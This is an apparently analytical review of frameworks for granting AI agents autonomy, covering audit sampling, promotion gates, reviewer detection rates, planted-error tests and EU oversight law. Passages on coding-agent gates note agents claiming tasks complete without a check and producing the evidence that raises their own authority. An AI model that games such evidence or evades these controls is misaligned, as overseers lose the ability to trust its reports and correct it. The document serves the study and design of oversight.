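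The LARA group had received the full training, while the other group had only a half-day general briefing. Li and Ye acknowledge that this probably widened the gap. They argue that an advantage of 13 to 17 points would remain even if training explained half the gap, but they assume that share. The percentages are also hard to interpret. They must measure something other than the number of activities, because architecture had five activities and testing had seven, and neither 67% of five nor 73% of seven is a whole number.

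The check also covered only tasks that LARA had placed at L1, so it could reveal tasks wrongly assigned to the agent but not tasks wrongly kept with people. Li and Ye report that the LARA group missed no opportunities to use an agent, while the other group missed 60% in architecture and 33% in testing. That result follows partly from the design, because LARA supplied the list of opportunities. Li and Ye call the comparison supportive evidence and attribute the perfect accuracy partly to the small sample.

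### The sandbox pilot

The main evidence on how an agent performs comes from a pilot in a sandbox, a test environment separate from live systems. The agent attempted each of six L1 tasks 20 times and completed 114 of the 120 runs (95%).

Li and Ye's abstract describes a decline in the share of work the agent completed, from 95% at L1 to about 70% at L2 and about 40% at L3. But all 120 runs were at L1, with 20 runs for each of six tasks. In the results section, the 70% refers to the quality of drafts and the 40% to useful suggestions, and Li and Ye don't report how many drafts or suggestions they assessed. They also report a statistically significant trend across the levels, but testing for one requires the same outcome measure at each level and a count of the attempts.

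The paper is more cautious in its discussion of threats to validity, where it says the pilot confirms LARA's predictions only for L1. Even that overstates the result, because the pilot shows only that an agent can do these six tasks fairly well. A useful score must also separate them from tasks the agent does badly. If the agent had also completed 95% of L2 tasks, the score would not have helped predict its success.

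The six failures fell on two tasks:

| Task | LARA score | Completed runs | Cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build packaging | 1.36 | 16 of 20 (80%) | Unusual file encoding from an old system |
| Test report generation | 1.55 | 18 of 20 (90%) | Missing row for a module with no defects |
| Four other L1 tasks | 2.0 or lower | 80 of 80 (100%) | None |

Build packaging scored lower than the test report, meaning it was rated readier, but it failed in four of its 20 runs and the test report failed in two of 20. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the score ranks tasks backwards. The pilot also gives no evidence that the score ranks tasks correctly within L1.

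A manager who relied on the overall 95% would expect one failure in 20 packaging runs, but there were four. The 80% success rate is uncertain, since 16 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. It also depends on which files the agent received. All four failures involved the old system, so a team that uses that system more often would probably see a lower success rate.

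Li and Ye argue that the packaging score was correct because the task is simple and the input didn't match its specification. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of difficulty, but the firm also uses the score to decide how much to check, and for that purpose the agent's mistakes count whatever caused them. Li and Ye also don't give a pass mark for the pilot, so it is unclear whether 16 completed runs out of 20 would move the task to L2.

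A 5% audit would probably have missed the problem. A random sample of six of the 120 outputs had only about a 27% chance of including at least one of the six failures. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to check 47 outputs, or 39% of the total.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure they examine. The faulty test reports would have been easy to miss, because a table without the extra row still looks complete. If the auditor recognised 70% of failures, the chance of a 5% audit finding any would drop to about 20%.

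### Better instructions for the same tasks

On the same six L1 tasks, Li and Ye compared ordinary prompts with structured prompts built from the eight-part task records. Completion rose from 75% to 95%. The time needed to write a prompt fell from about four hours to one, and outputs varied much less between prompt authors.

The tasks were the same under both kinds of prompt, so they would have been placed at L1 under LARA either way. With ordinary prompts, a quarter of the attempts failed, even though a 5% spot check is considered suitable for L1 work under LARA. Readiness therefore depends on how well someone has specified the task as well as on the task itself, and a firm that copies the scores without writing the records may not get the same results.

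The size of the effect is uncertain. Li and Ye describe the comparison as 20 prompt pairs. If each pair counts as one trial, completions rose from 15 to 19, which could be luck. Li and Ye also tested the structured prompts second, so they may have learned from the first round. If the effect is real, though, it is far larger than the audit's. Cutting failures from 25% to 5% removes four fifths of the errors, while even a perfect 5% audit corrects only one in twenty on average.

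The pilot's failures support the same conclusion. In response, Li and Ye left the scores unchanged but now require the task records to state which file encodings to accept and how to report a count of zero.

### The missing comparison between modes

Li and Ye didn't compare how much error remains under different collaboration modes. They didn't measure how many faulty L2 drafts a reviewer would approve, or how many mistakes people make in human-led work at L3. They also didn't test the modes on new cases, whereas *READY or Not* (2026) describes checking a review policy on cases that evaluators set aside while choosing it.

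The trials also didn't compare LARA with two simple alternatives: having people do all the same tasks, and requiring approval before release for every task an agent handles. Without the first comparison, the 95% is hard to judge, because staff who package builds may also have trouble with files from the old system. Approving every task would take more reviewing time than LARA, but it would avoid about three weeks of writing task records and might leave fewer errors. Unless someone tests that approach, a firm can't tell what it gains by sorting tasks into levels.

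Reviewers could have checked the pilot's 120 outputs under both a 5% audit and full approval, without knowing which six were faulty. This would have given a rough first estimate of how often they catch faulty outputs and how often they spoil good ones.

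## A decision table in which the agent earns autonomy by its record

LARA's five scores mainly describe the task. The Human-AI Integration Framework (*HAIF*; Bara, 2026) adds the agent's own results to the assessment and replaces the average with a lookup table. It is meant for teams that plan in short cycles, such as two-week sprints. Bara has not tested it in the field and describes its numbers as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

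### Four ratings and a table

The team rates each task on four inputs. Structuredness is how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are. Verifiability is how feasible it is to check the output. It is low when checking takes subjective expert judgement and high when software could run an objective check. Consequence of error is low for internal mistakes that someone can correct, and high for legal, financial, safety or reputational harm. Demonstrated capability is the quality the team has observed from the agent on this type of task, rated as unproven, emerging, established or mature.

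The ratings lead to one of four autonomy tiers or to a ban on AI. Higher-numbered tiers give the agent more autonomy, the reverse of LARA's numbering.

| Tier | What the agent does | What people check | Collaboration mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-restricted | Nothing | Their own work | Fully human work |
| Tier 1, assisted | Supports a person who does the task | The work, as they do it | Human-led work |
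| Tier 2, supervised | Produces the output | Every output before delivery, against a checklist | Approval before release |
| Tier 3, monitored | Produces the output without prior review | A sample afterwards, alongside automated checks | Sampled audit |
| Tier 4, bounded | Works alone within set limits | Exceptions, the limits themselves and a periodic audit | Closest to sampled audit |

Bara recommends that teams without past data start Tier 3 with a 20% sample, four times LARA's spot check, and reduce it as the error rate settles. Tier 2 takes much more effort because people review every output, which Bara estimates takes 30–60% of the effort of doing the task by hand.

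This is the table that turns the ratings into a tier:

| Structuredness | Verifiability | Capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
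| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Low on either or both | Low on either or both | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

The compliance report is well structured because it follows a template, and it is easy to verify if someone can compare each figure with the trading records. A false figure has serious consequences. If the agent's capability is established, the task goes to Tier 2, where an officer approves each report before release. The law requires this approval in Li and Ye's example, whereas under LARA's floor rule the officer must write the report. The task would stay at Tier 2 even if the agent's capability were mature, because no task with a high consequence of error can go higher.

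If the agent has never produced such a report, its capability is unproven and the report becomes AI-restricted. The officer then does all the work, even though the template, the checks and the consequences are the same as before.

### Getting the first evidence

Bara's key rule is that the capability rating can rise only through evidence the team gathers at lower tiers. An agent that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, however good it is at other things. The rule stops a team from giving an agent a high rating because of its reputation or an impressive demonstration.

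For high-consequence tasks, though, the rule creates a deadlock. AI-restricted means the team forbids AI involvement, so the agent can't produce the reports that would supply the evidence. Bara's quick-start guide advises teams without evidence to begin at Tier 1 or Tier 2. This advice would break the deadlock, but it contradicts the table.

The next step also has a gap. The agent's capability must go from unproven to emerging before it becomes established, but the table has no row for a task with high structuredness, high verifiability and emerging capability. Seven of the 36 possible combinations of structuredness, verifiability and capability have no row.

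One solution is to let the agent write drafts that nobody uses. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents inside companies, includes a "shadow" level at which the agent drafts an action but never executes it. The securities firm could have its officer write the reports as usual and compare them with the agent's drafts, so the agent would build a record before any regulator saw its work.

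### Promotion and demotion

Bara recommends that a task spend at least three cycles at Tier 1 before moving to Tier 2, five at Tier 2 before moving to Tier 3, and eight at Tier 3 before moving to Tier 4. Moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 therefore takes at least 16 cycles, or 32 weeks if each cycle is a two-week sprint. The error rate must also be below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors in the period, and whoever is responsible for validation must confirm that the team can carry out the checks at the new tier.

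Demotion is faster than promotion. A task moves down immediately after a critical error, after two consecutive cycles above the error threshold, or when the team lacks capacity to check the work. Any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. Bara made the rules asymmetric to counter the temptation to delegate too early.

These rules leave out the most important number, because Bara gives no error threshold for any tier. They also count cycles instead of outputs, so a firm that files compliance reports once a quarter could complete five two-week sprints without filing any. Demoting a task because the team lacks checking capacity can make the shortage worse, since a task that drops from Tier 3 to Tier 2 needs a review of every output instead of a sample. To avoid this, the team would have to give the agent less work at the same time.

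The first promotion has a different weakness. The agent only helps at Tier 1 but produces the whole output at Tier 2, so an officer who finds it reliable at fetching figures has not yet seen it complete a report. On evidence for promotion, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an agent's ability to analyse something well does not show that it can safely act on the analysis.

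Bara demonstrates the framework with an invented software team, but the example departs from the table. The team places an update to user documentation at Tier 2, rating capability as emerging and both verifiability and consequence as medium. The table doesn't assign Tier 2 to those ratings at any level of structuredness. The documentation needs significant revision, and the team moves the task down to Tier 1, where it would have started under the table if its structuredness was low or medium.

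### What the table gains and loses

A table can make one rating decisive without a separate floor rule like LARA's. In HAIF, every cell in the high-consequence column is Tier 2 or lower. HAIF's table also includes verifiability, which LARA leaves out.

The cap on high-consequence tasks matters more once the agent's record counts, because a good record could otherwise outweigh a serious risk. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) puts the record into a weighted score: 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, with each input between 0 and 1. A rise of 0.4 in trust offsets an increase in risk from 0 to 1. Like HAIF, this scheme promotes agents more slowly than it demotes them. Raising an agent's authority takes three consecutive good readings, but a single large drop can reduce it. The results come only from simulation.

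Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue on theoretical grounds that an agent's performance should raise its authority only up to a limit that performance can't change. HAIF's Tier 2 cap is such a limit, as long as the team doesn't lower the consequence rating to get around it.

The table's main disadvantage is that someone has to fill in every cell. LARA's formula gives a level for all 3,125 combinations of its five scores. HAIF has only 108 combinations of ratings, but its table assigns no tier to 21 of them. The table also doesn't show how close a task is to the next tier. If the firm rated the verifiability of the compliance report as medium instead of high, the report would drop from approval before release to human-led work. Bara reports no test of whether raters would agree on that distinction.

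### Gates for coding agents

HAIF uses the same kind of evidence, an error rate over several cycles, for every promotion. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes a different condition, or gate, for each level of a coding agent's autonomy. At L0 the agent only suggests code, and at L1 it edits files with a person's approval. At L2 it completes tasks without step-by-step approval, and a person reviews only the claims of completion that lack a successful check. At L3 several agents build on each other's work while a person audits samples. At L4 agents merge and deploy code unattended.

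The proposed target for L3 is that at least 95% of the items an agent marks as complete have an independent check after the last edit. An agent would automatically lose its level if a measure passed its limit in repeated tests or live results, for example after a model upgrade.

Khan and Kumar K S analysed 45 sessions with a coding agent, all from one developer's computer, to measure how far current practice is from that target. Of 322 to-do items that the agent completed after editing files, only 42% had a check between the edit and the claim of completion. They also estimate that 23% of the exchanges in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17% to 36%). Other developers and agents may have quite different rates.

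The measured rate also depends on the software that recognises checks. On the same sessions, the first version found no check in 42% of code-editing exchanges and the final version found none in 25%, largely because the first version missed informal checks such as opening the edited page in a browser. The agent would have failed a gate with a 30% limit under the first version and passed it under the final one.

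Code could pass the gate without working, because the prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as proof. The agent also chooses many of the checks itself, and Zhang and Zhang warn about agents producing the evidence that increases their own authority. Khan and Kumar K S have not built the part of the system that would enforce the levels, so there is no field evidence for the gates.

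### A protocol for satellite-image agents

Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, propose gates for agents that analyse satellite images in emergencies, for example to map a flood. Their ladder of autonomy adapts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, and an agent moves up one rung at a time by passing a gate:

| Stage | Setting | What the agent must show |
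|---|---|---|
| R1 | Benchmark tasks, some of them impossible to answer | Repeated success, and refusal when the data can't answer the question |
| R2 | Replays of past emergencies | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered at the time |
| R3 | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts across types of event |
| R4 | Live work under normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
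| R5 | Low-consequence parts of the work, without approval | No drift in performance, or it loses the permission |

The emergency service sets the thresholds. An agent that fails a gate moves down.

R1 is stricter than an ordinary accuracy test because the agent has to succeed repeatedly. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k runs would all succeed is the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c, k) / C(n, k). Angelidis and colleagues suggest k = 5. In Li and Ye's pilot, the agent succeeded in 16 of 20 runs of the build-packaging task, so its estimated chance of succeeding in five out of five is only 28%.

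No agent has formally passed R1, partly because none of the 12 benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed reports both repeated success and refusals. They also note that nobody has published a replay or shadow study of a satellite-image agent. The later gates are therefore also untested, and Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles.

### How long a clean record has to be

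All of these schemes assume that an agent with a good record will continue to do good work. Even if nothing changes, a short record supports only a weak prediction. If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a firm needs enough clean runs to make that chance 5% or less:

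n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Checked runs needed, all error-free | Total runs if people check 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 145 |
| 5% | 59 | 295 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,975 |

A common shortcut for estimating the upper limit on the failure rate is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs, so 300 clean runs support a rate below about 1%. A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the same claim from 299 to 473.

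HAIF's minimum periods can fall far short of this. Bara's invented team delivers three API endpoints (connections between programs) in one sprint. At that pace, five clean sprints would produce 15 endpoints and rule out only failure rates above about 18%. The evidence can be even weaker for the move from Tier 3 to Tier 4, because people check only a sample of the work at Tier 3. If a team produces five unit tests a sprint and checks 20% of them, it will have checked eight tests after eight sprints. Finding no failures in those eight would rule out only failure rates above about 31%, though Tier 3's automated checks would add some evidence.

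### Errors that nobody recorded

The calculation requires a count of all failures, but a firm's records include only the ones someone noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, gives the same shortcut for when no harm was recorded, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the compliance officer catches 70% of wrong reports, the firm needs 427 approved reports without a correction, instead of 299, to support an error rate below 1%. If the officer approves reports without reading them, no number of approvals can support that rate.

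*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) promotes an agent on a skill when people correct its outputs less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a limit, and a person authorises the change. If a validated automatic quality score is available, the outputs must also meet a standard on it. Promotion by record can reward careless checking, because a reviewer who gradually stops reading would produce the same falling correction rate as an improving agent. The rule also can't promote an agent that has needed no corrections for several periods, because its correction rate can't fall any further.

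Weber and Taneja acknowledge that reviewers can be inattentive and recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them. Bara suggests the same checks for experienced teams but expects them to be among the first practices that teams drop under pressure. Weber and Taneja's trial used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with a language model as the judge. It didn't test whether the promoted agents later did good work, so their promotion rule has no field evidence either.

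### When the work or the agent changes

A clean record is also weak evidence about kinds of work it doesn't include. In Li and Ye's pilot, all four packaging failures involved files from one old system, and 299 clean runs on other files would not have revealed the problem. An agent can also build up a good record on short, answerable tasks and still do badly on long or impossible ones. Angelidis and colleagues describe a benchmark of disaster tasks in which the best of five agents trailed an expert solution by 7 percentage points on tasks that needed two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on tasks that needed 11 or more. On another benchmark, the model that solved the largest number of answerable tasks rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while a slightly less accurate model rejected 90%.

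One reasonable defence of promotion in stages is that each decision only has to cover the next period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument about aircraft. A test programme of perhaps 1,000 flights can't show that an aircraft type will be safe over its whole lifetime, which may include 100 million to a billion flights, but it may support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. Similarly, a firm could grant sampled audit for the next few hundred reports and then decide again. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since worked out a formal version of the argument for self-driving cars. The argument still depends on the next period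 being similar to the last one.

When conditions change, the old record keeps some of its value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much for a self-driving car that has completed 1,000 driving scenarios in winter without failure. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, the winter record counts as about 120 failure-free scenarios in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence about summer, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The inputs are illustrative, so the ratio of about eight to one doesn't apply to compliance reports.

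In that example the car's software stays the same. A model update is harder to handle because the agent changes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave system changes to future work. HAIF doesn't specify whether an updated model counts as a new agent. A new agent's capability is unproven, so the compliance report would drop from Tier 2 to AI-restricted on the day of the update. Otherwise, the updated model keeps the old one's whole record. Zhang and Zhang recommend measuring an agent again after a change of model or provider, which is more sensible than either option.

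For the compliance report, this could take fairly little work. The firm already has the correct figures for past reports, so it could run the updated agent on 299 of them and have software compare the results. If the software found no errors, that would support an error rate below 1% on similar reports. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cautions that test results apply only to the environment that produced them. Past reports can't include a field that the regulator adds next quarter, so an officer would still have to check the first reports that contain it, even if the agent had earned a lighter check on all the others.

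## Financial-services profiles that classify an agent by how it is actually supervised

A firm that gives an agent more autonomy because of its record is also relying on the officer who checked the agent's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) includes that officer's behaviour in the agent's rating. If the software requires approval but the officer approves everything without looking, the paper rates the agent as one that works without approval.

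The proposal is a September 2026 working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons. It responds partly to a gap in US guidance on model risk. The federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of that guidance in April 2026, so banks and examiners have no shared terms for what an agent may do.

### Four axes

A profile covers one deployment, meaning a particular model version with its tools, credentials, settings and owner. It places the deployment on four axes:

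- The autonomy tier is how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it can't continue.
- The operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, is the setting, including the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
- The action classes are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, out of twelve that run roughly from easy to hard to undo.
- The control envelope is the set of safeguards around the agent, chosen from a catalogue of 55.

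The firm then claims that the agent works reliably at that tier, in that setting, for those actions and under those safeguards. Someone can test each part of the claim separately. For the compliance report, the firm could let the agent draft, which is fully reversible, but prohibit it from filing with a regulator, which is irreversible and has legal effect.

Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk under this scheme. Judging only by the agents' actions, Hsu and colleagues consider an agent that reads data unsupervised less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

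| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Closest collaboration mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | The person is already doing it | Human-led work |
| T1 | Performs single actions when a person asks | The person | Human-led work |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task; a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Approval before release |
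| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set hazards | The person, when the agent asks | Sampled audit, if someone later checks a sample |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Sampled audit, if someone later checks a sample |
| U | Unknown, because the firm hasn't specified the limits or the fallback | Nobody defined | None |

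A firm that finds a deployment classified as U, for "unprofiled", must fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk. A higher tier isn't always more dangerous, since a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

Strong results in one part of a profile do not offset weak results in another, and a failed safety condition blocks the profile however well the agent performs otherwise. Evidence has three levels of strength: the firm's own documents, the firm's own tests, and tests by an independent assessor. Each of the four axes has its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of these.

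A profile records whether a firm actually uses the collaboration mode it has chosen, whereas LARA and HAIF recommend a mode.

### When approval does not count

The main rule separates T2 from T3. A deployment counts as T2 only if its approval records show that people consider proposals before approving them, taking time over them and sometimes editing or rejecting them. If the records show that people consistently accept proposals reflexively, the deployment is T3, whatever its settings require.

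A compulsory approval step raises the review share to 100% but does not determine the detection rate. LARA and HAIF both assign approval before release without requiring anyone to measure that rate. Here, a deployment with a very low detection rate should lose its T2 status.

The T3 label may still make such a deployment look better supervised than it is. A proper T3 agent asks for help with doubtful cases, so a person can concentrate on them. An agent built for T2 asks for approval of every material action and may have no way to mark the doubtful ones. If its reviewer accepts everything, the firm has neither a working human check nor the tested safe state that T4 requires. Relabelling gives the firm's risk committee an accurate description but doesn't add the missing safeguard. Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing the reviewer to engage when specific hazards or regulatory triggers arise, which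 may be necessary to keep a deployment at T2.

The rule is also unclear about new deployments, which have no approvals to examine. Hsu and colleagues accept the software's settings as initial evidence of the tier, but also propose treating claims without evidence as unprofiled. They don't say how many approvals are needed to establish the tier, or at what approval time or rejection rate T2 becomes T3.

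### What approval records can prove

**Approval time** is better evidence of careless review than of careful review. An officer who approves a long report four seconds after opening it didn't read it then, but may have checked a batch of reports in another program and approved them here afterwards. A long approval time proves little, because the report may have been left open over lunch.

A corrected figure suggests that the officer compared the report with the trading records, but a moved comma shows only that the officer looked at that sentence. An edit can also make a correct figure wrong.

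Rejections depend on how often the agent is wrong as well as on how often the officer notices. A careful officer working with an excellent agent would reject and edit very little, so rejections and edits become less informative as agents improve, and at worst a firm could lose its T2 rating because its agent makes few mistakes.

**What the reviewer sees** can show that a proper check was impossible, but not that one took place. Hsu and colleagues want the screen to show the specific resource that an action will affect and the consequences of approval. An officer can't catch a wrong figure if the screen shows only a report number and an "approve" button. Even if it shows the figures beside the trading records, the officer may approve the report without comparing them.

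**Sampled review quality** is measured by examining a sample of the officer's reviews. If a second person rechecks approved reports, the firm can directly estimate the remaining error in real work. The estimate will be too low if the second reviewer misses the same mistakes, and when errors are rare, the firm needs a large sample to find any.

**Planted errors**, like Weber and Taneja's seeded checks, measure the detection rate directly. The system blocks the planted proposals before they take effect.

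Firms have an incentive to make their approval records look good. A manager could tell officers to wait thirty seconds before approving and to change a word now and then. The recorded review times and edit rate would improve even if the officers caught no wrong figures. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, provided the officers can't recognise the errors as planted.

### Two readings of a 99% approval rate

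Suppose a firm's log covers 1,000 compliance reports. The officer approved 990 of them unchanged and corrected the other ten. Two very different situations would produce this log:

| Hypothetical log | Accurate agent, attentive officer | Error-prone agent, inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports approved unchanged | 990 (99%) | 990 (99%) |
| Reports corrected | 10 | 10 |
| Reports wrong before review | 11 | 100 |
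| Reports still wrong after review | 1 (0.1%) | 90 (9%) |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 (90%) | 5 (10%) |

The log contains only the first two rows. If the officer never spoils a correct report, the fraction of reports corrected is pd, where p is the agent's error rate and d is the fraction of errors the officer detects. We can tell from the log that pd is 1%, but not what p or d is. The remaining error rate is p − pd, which is zero if the agent gets 1% of reports wrong and the officer catches them all, and 9% if the agent gets 10% wrong and the officer catches a tenth of them.

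The firm can estimate the officer's detection rate by planting errors. If it adds 50 wrong reports to the 1,000 in the queue and the officer catches 45, the estimated detection rate is 90%. The agent's error rate is then about 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or 1.1%, and about 0.1% of reports remain wrong. If the officer catches only five, the same calculation gives an error rate of 10%, with 9% of reports still wrong.

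Fifty planted errors are enough to tell these two officers apart, since the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 78% to 97% for the attentive officer and 3% to 22% for the inattentive one. But even if the 1% correction rate is exact, the error remaining after the inattentive officer's review could be anywhere from about 4% to 29%. A smaller test is even less precise. An officer who catches five out of five planted errors could have a true detection rate as low as 55%.

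Rechecking 100 of the approved reports would also distinguish the two cases, because it would find about nine wrong reports in the bad case and probably none in the good one. But it takes twice as many reviews as planting errors does, and it relies on a second person to recognise each mistake, whereas the firm already knows what the planted errors are.

The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If staff plant blank fields while the agent's actual mistakes are plausible figures from the wrong quarter, the test will overstate the detection rate. Fifty planted errors among 11 real ones might also make an officer more watchful than usual. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. The tests also don't show how often the officer introduces errors into correct reports, so the firm would have to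 recheck some of the officer's edits.

### From a rating to a permission

A profile describes what a deployment may do, but it doesn't grant or remove access. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, covers that step with the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An ACAP is the written authorisation for one agent system in one workflow, so a firm that uses the same agent in two workflows needs two. It has seven sections:

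| Section | Content | Invented entry for the compliance report |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, limits and named owner | Prepare the quarterly report and nothing else |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and jurisdictions | Trading records, the template and the regulator's portal |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with a checkpoint and approver for each consequential one | Drafting permitted; filing only after an officer approves; changing trading records prohibited |
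| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means of enforcing section C | The portal rejects any report without an approval |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Results required for release and for wider authority | Error rate on past reports |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Activity logs, drift, incidents and versions | Approval log and errors found after filing |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates and triggers for reassessment | Two signatures and a review every quarter |

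Two people must approve every ACAP. The deployment owner is responsible for the agent's results in the workflow, and the accountable risk owner accepts the risk. Both approve the draft before engineers build the system and sign again before it goes live. Security or compliance staff also sign where the risk tier requires it.

Every limit in section C needs a technical control in section D that the agent can't bypass in normal operation. Most of these controls work through identity and access management, the system that determines which accounts can use which tools and data. Firms can add rate limits, transaction limits and spending caps. They must also test that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely. A prompt telling the agent not to file without approval would not be enough, because the agent could ignore it. If the portal rejects unapproved reports, they won't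 be filed even if the agent ignores the prompt.

When one agent calls another, the second may do only what both agents' ACAPs allow. A drafting agent that isn't authorized to file reports therefore can't get one filed by passing it to an agent that is.

The firm reassesses the authorisation on a schedule and after an incident, signs of drift, or a change in the agent's scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier. It must revise the ACAP and obtain new approvals before it expands the agent's authority.

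The World Economic Forum recognises that approval can become routine. It recommends rotating approvers and running regular exercises on cases with known answers, which are similar to planted errors. However, a firm could complete all seven sections of an ACAP and still have an officer who approves reports unread, because the completion criteria include no minimum detection rate and the listed triggers for reassessment don't include a careless reviewer.

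The two instruments would work better together. The firm could add a trigger to section G that cuts off the agent's access to the filing portal, until both owners sign again, if planted errors show that a T2 deployment has become T3 in practice. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar sequence for model updates, in which a new version suspends a payment agent's profile until someone retests it.

### Human oversight under EU law

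The World Economic Forum presents parts of the ACAP as documented evidence of compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The article's text as of July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

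The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, so it doesn't prescribe one collaboration mode. For remote biometric identification, however, it requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

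The article also sets no minimum detection rate. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an officer can know about the bias and still miss most errors. A log of four-second approvals would weaken a firm's claim of effective oversight, though the article doesn't name approval time or any other measure as the test.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

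### Untested effects and the cost of records

Neither Hsu and colleagues nor the World Economic Forum reports testing whether their instrument reduces errors. The World Economic Forum based its playbook on working-group meetings, workshops and interviews. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words, or which measures in a profile predict real incidents. The T2 rule is well reasoned, because an unread approval can't correct anything, but nobody has shown that firms improve their checking after a T3 finding.

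Neither document gives a figure for the cost of keeping these records. Hsu and colleagues expect profiles based on documents or the firm's own tests to be inexpensive, but they plan to measure the effort and would reconsider if it is too high. The World Economic Forum suggests more detail for riskier deployments and advises firms to write down the expected benefit first so they can weigh it against the overhead.

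Recording supervision also has a downside for staff, because a log of approval times, edits and missed test errors shows in detail how each officer works. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the log to punish people.

Planted errors are a much heavier burden for a firm that files few reports. In the hypothetical log, 50 planted reports add 5% to the officer's reviewing, plus the time someone spends writing convincing mistakes. Both of Hsu and colleagues' example profiles expire after a month, or sooner if the deployment changes materially. A firm that repeated the full test at each renewal would need 600 planted reports a year. If it files only 20 real reports a quarter, having a second officer check every one would take 80 extra reviews a year and would also correct real errors.

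## Choosing the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target

LARA fixes the review share in advance, at 5% for one level and 100% for the next, and leaves the firm to find out how many errors remain. With READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), the organisation instead decides first how reliable the work must be after human checking, then looks for the cheapest checking that achieves it. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published the method with university co-authors in September 2026. Their paper, *READY or Not*, applies it to audits of hospital records.

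### From a target to a policy

A review policy is a rule for deciding which of an agent's outputs a person checks. READY selects the policy π that solves

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

R(π) is the probability that a case ends up right once the agent and any reviewer have finished with it. C(π) is the average cost per case, including the agent's running costs and the reviewer's time. Y is the reliability target. The organisation discards every policy that falls short of the target and chooses the cheapest of the rest. If none is left, the agent isn't ready for that target under any policy the organisation considered.

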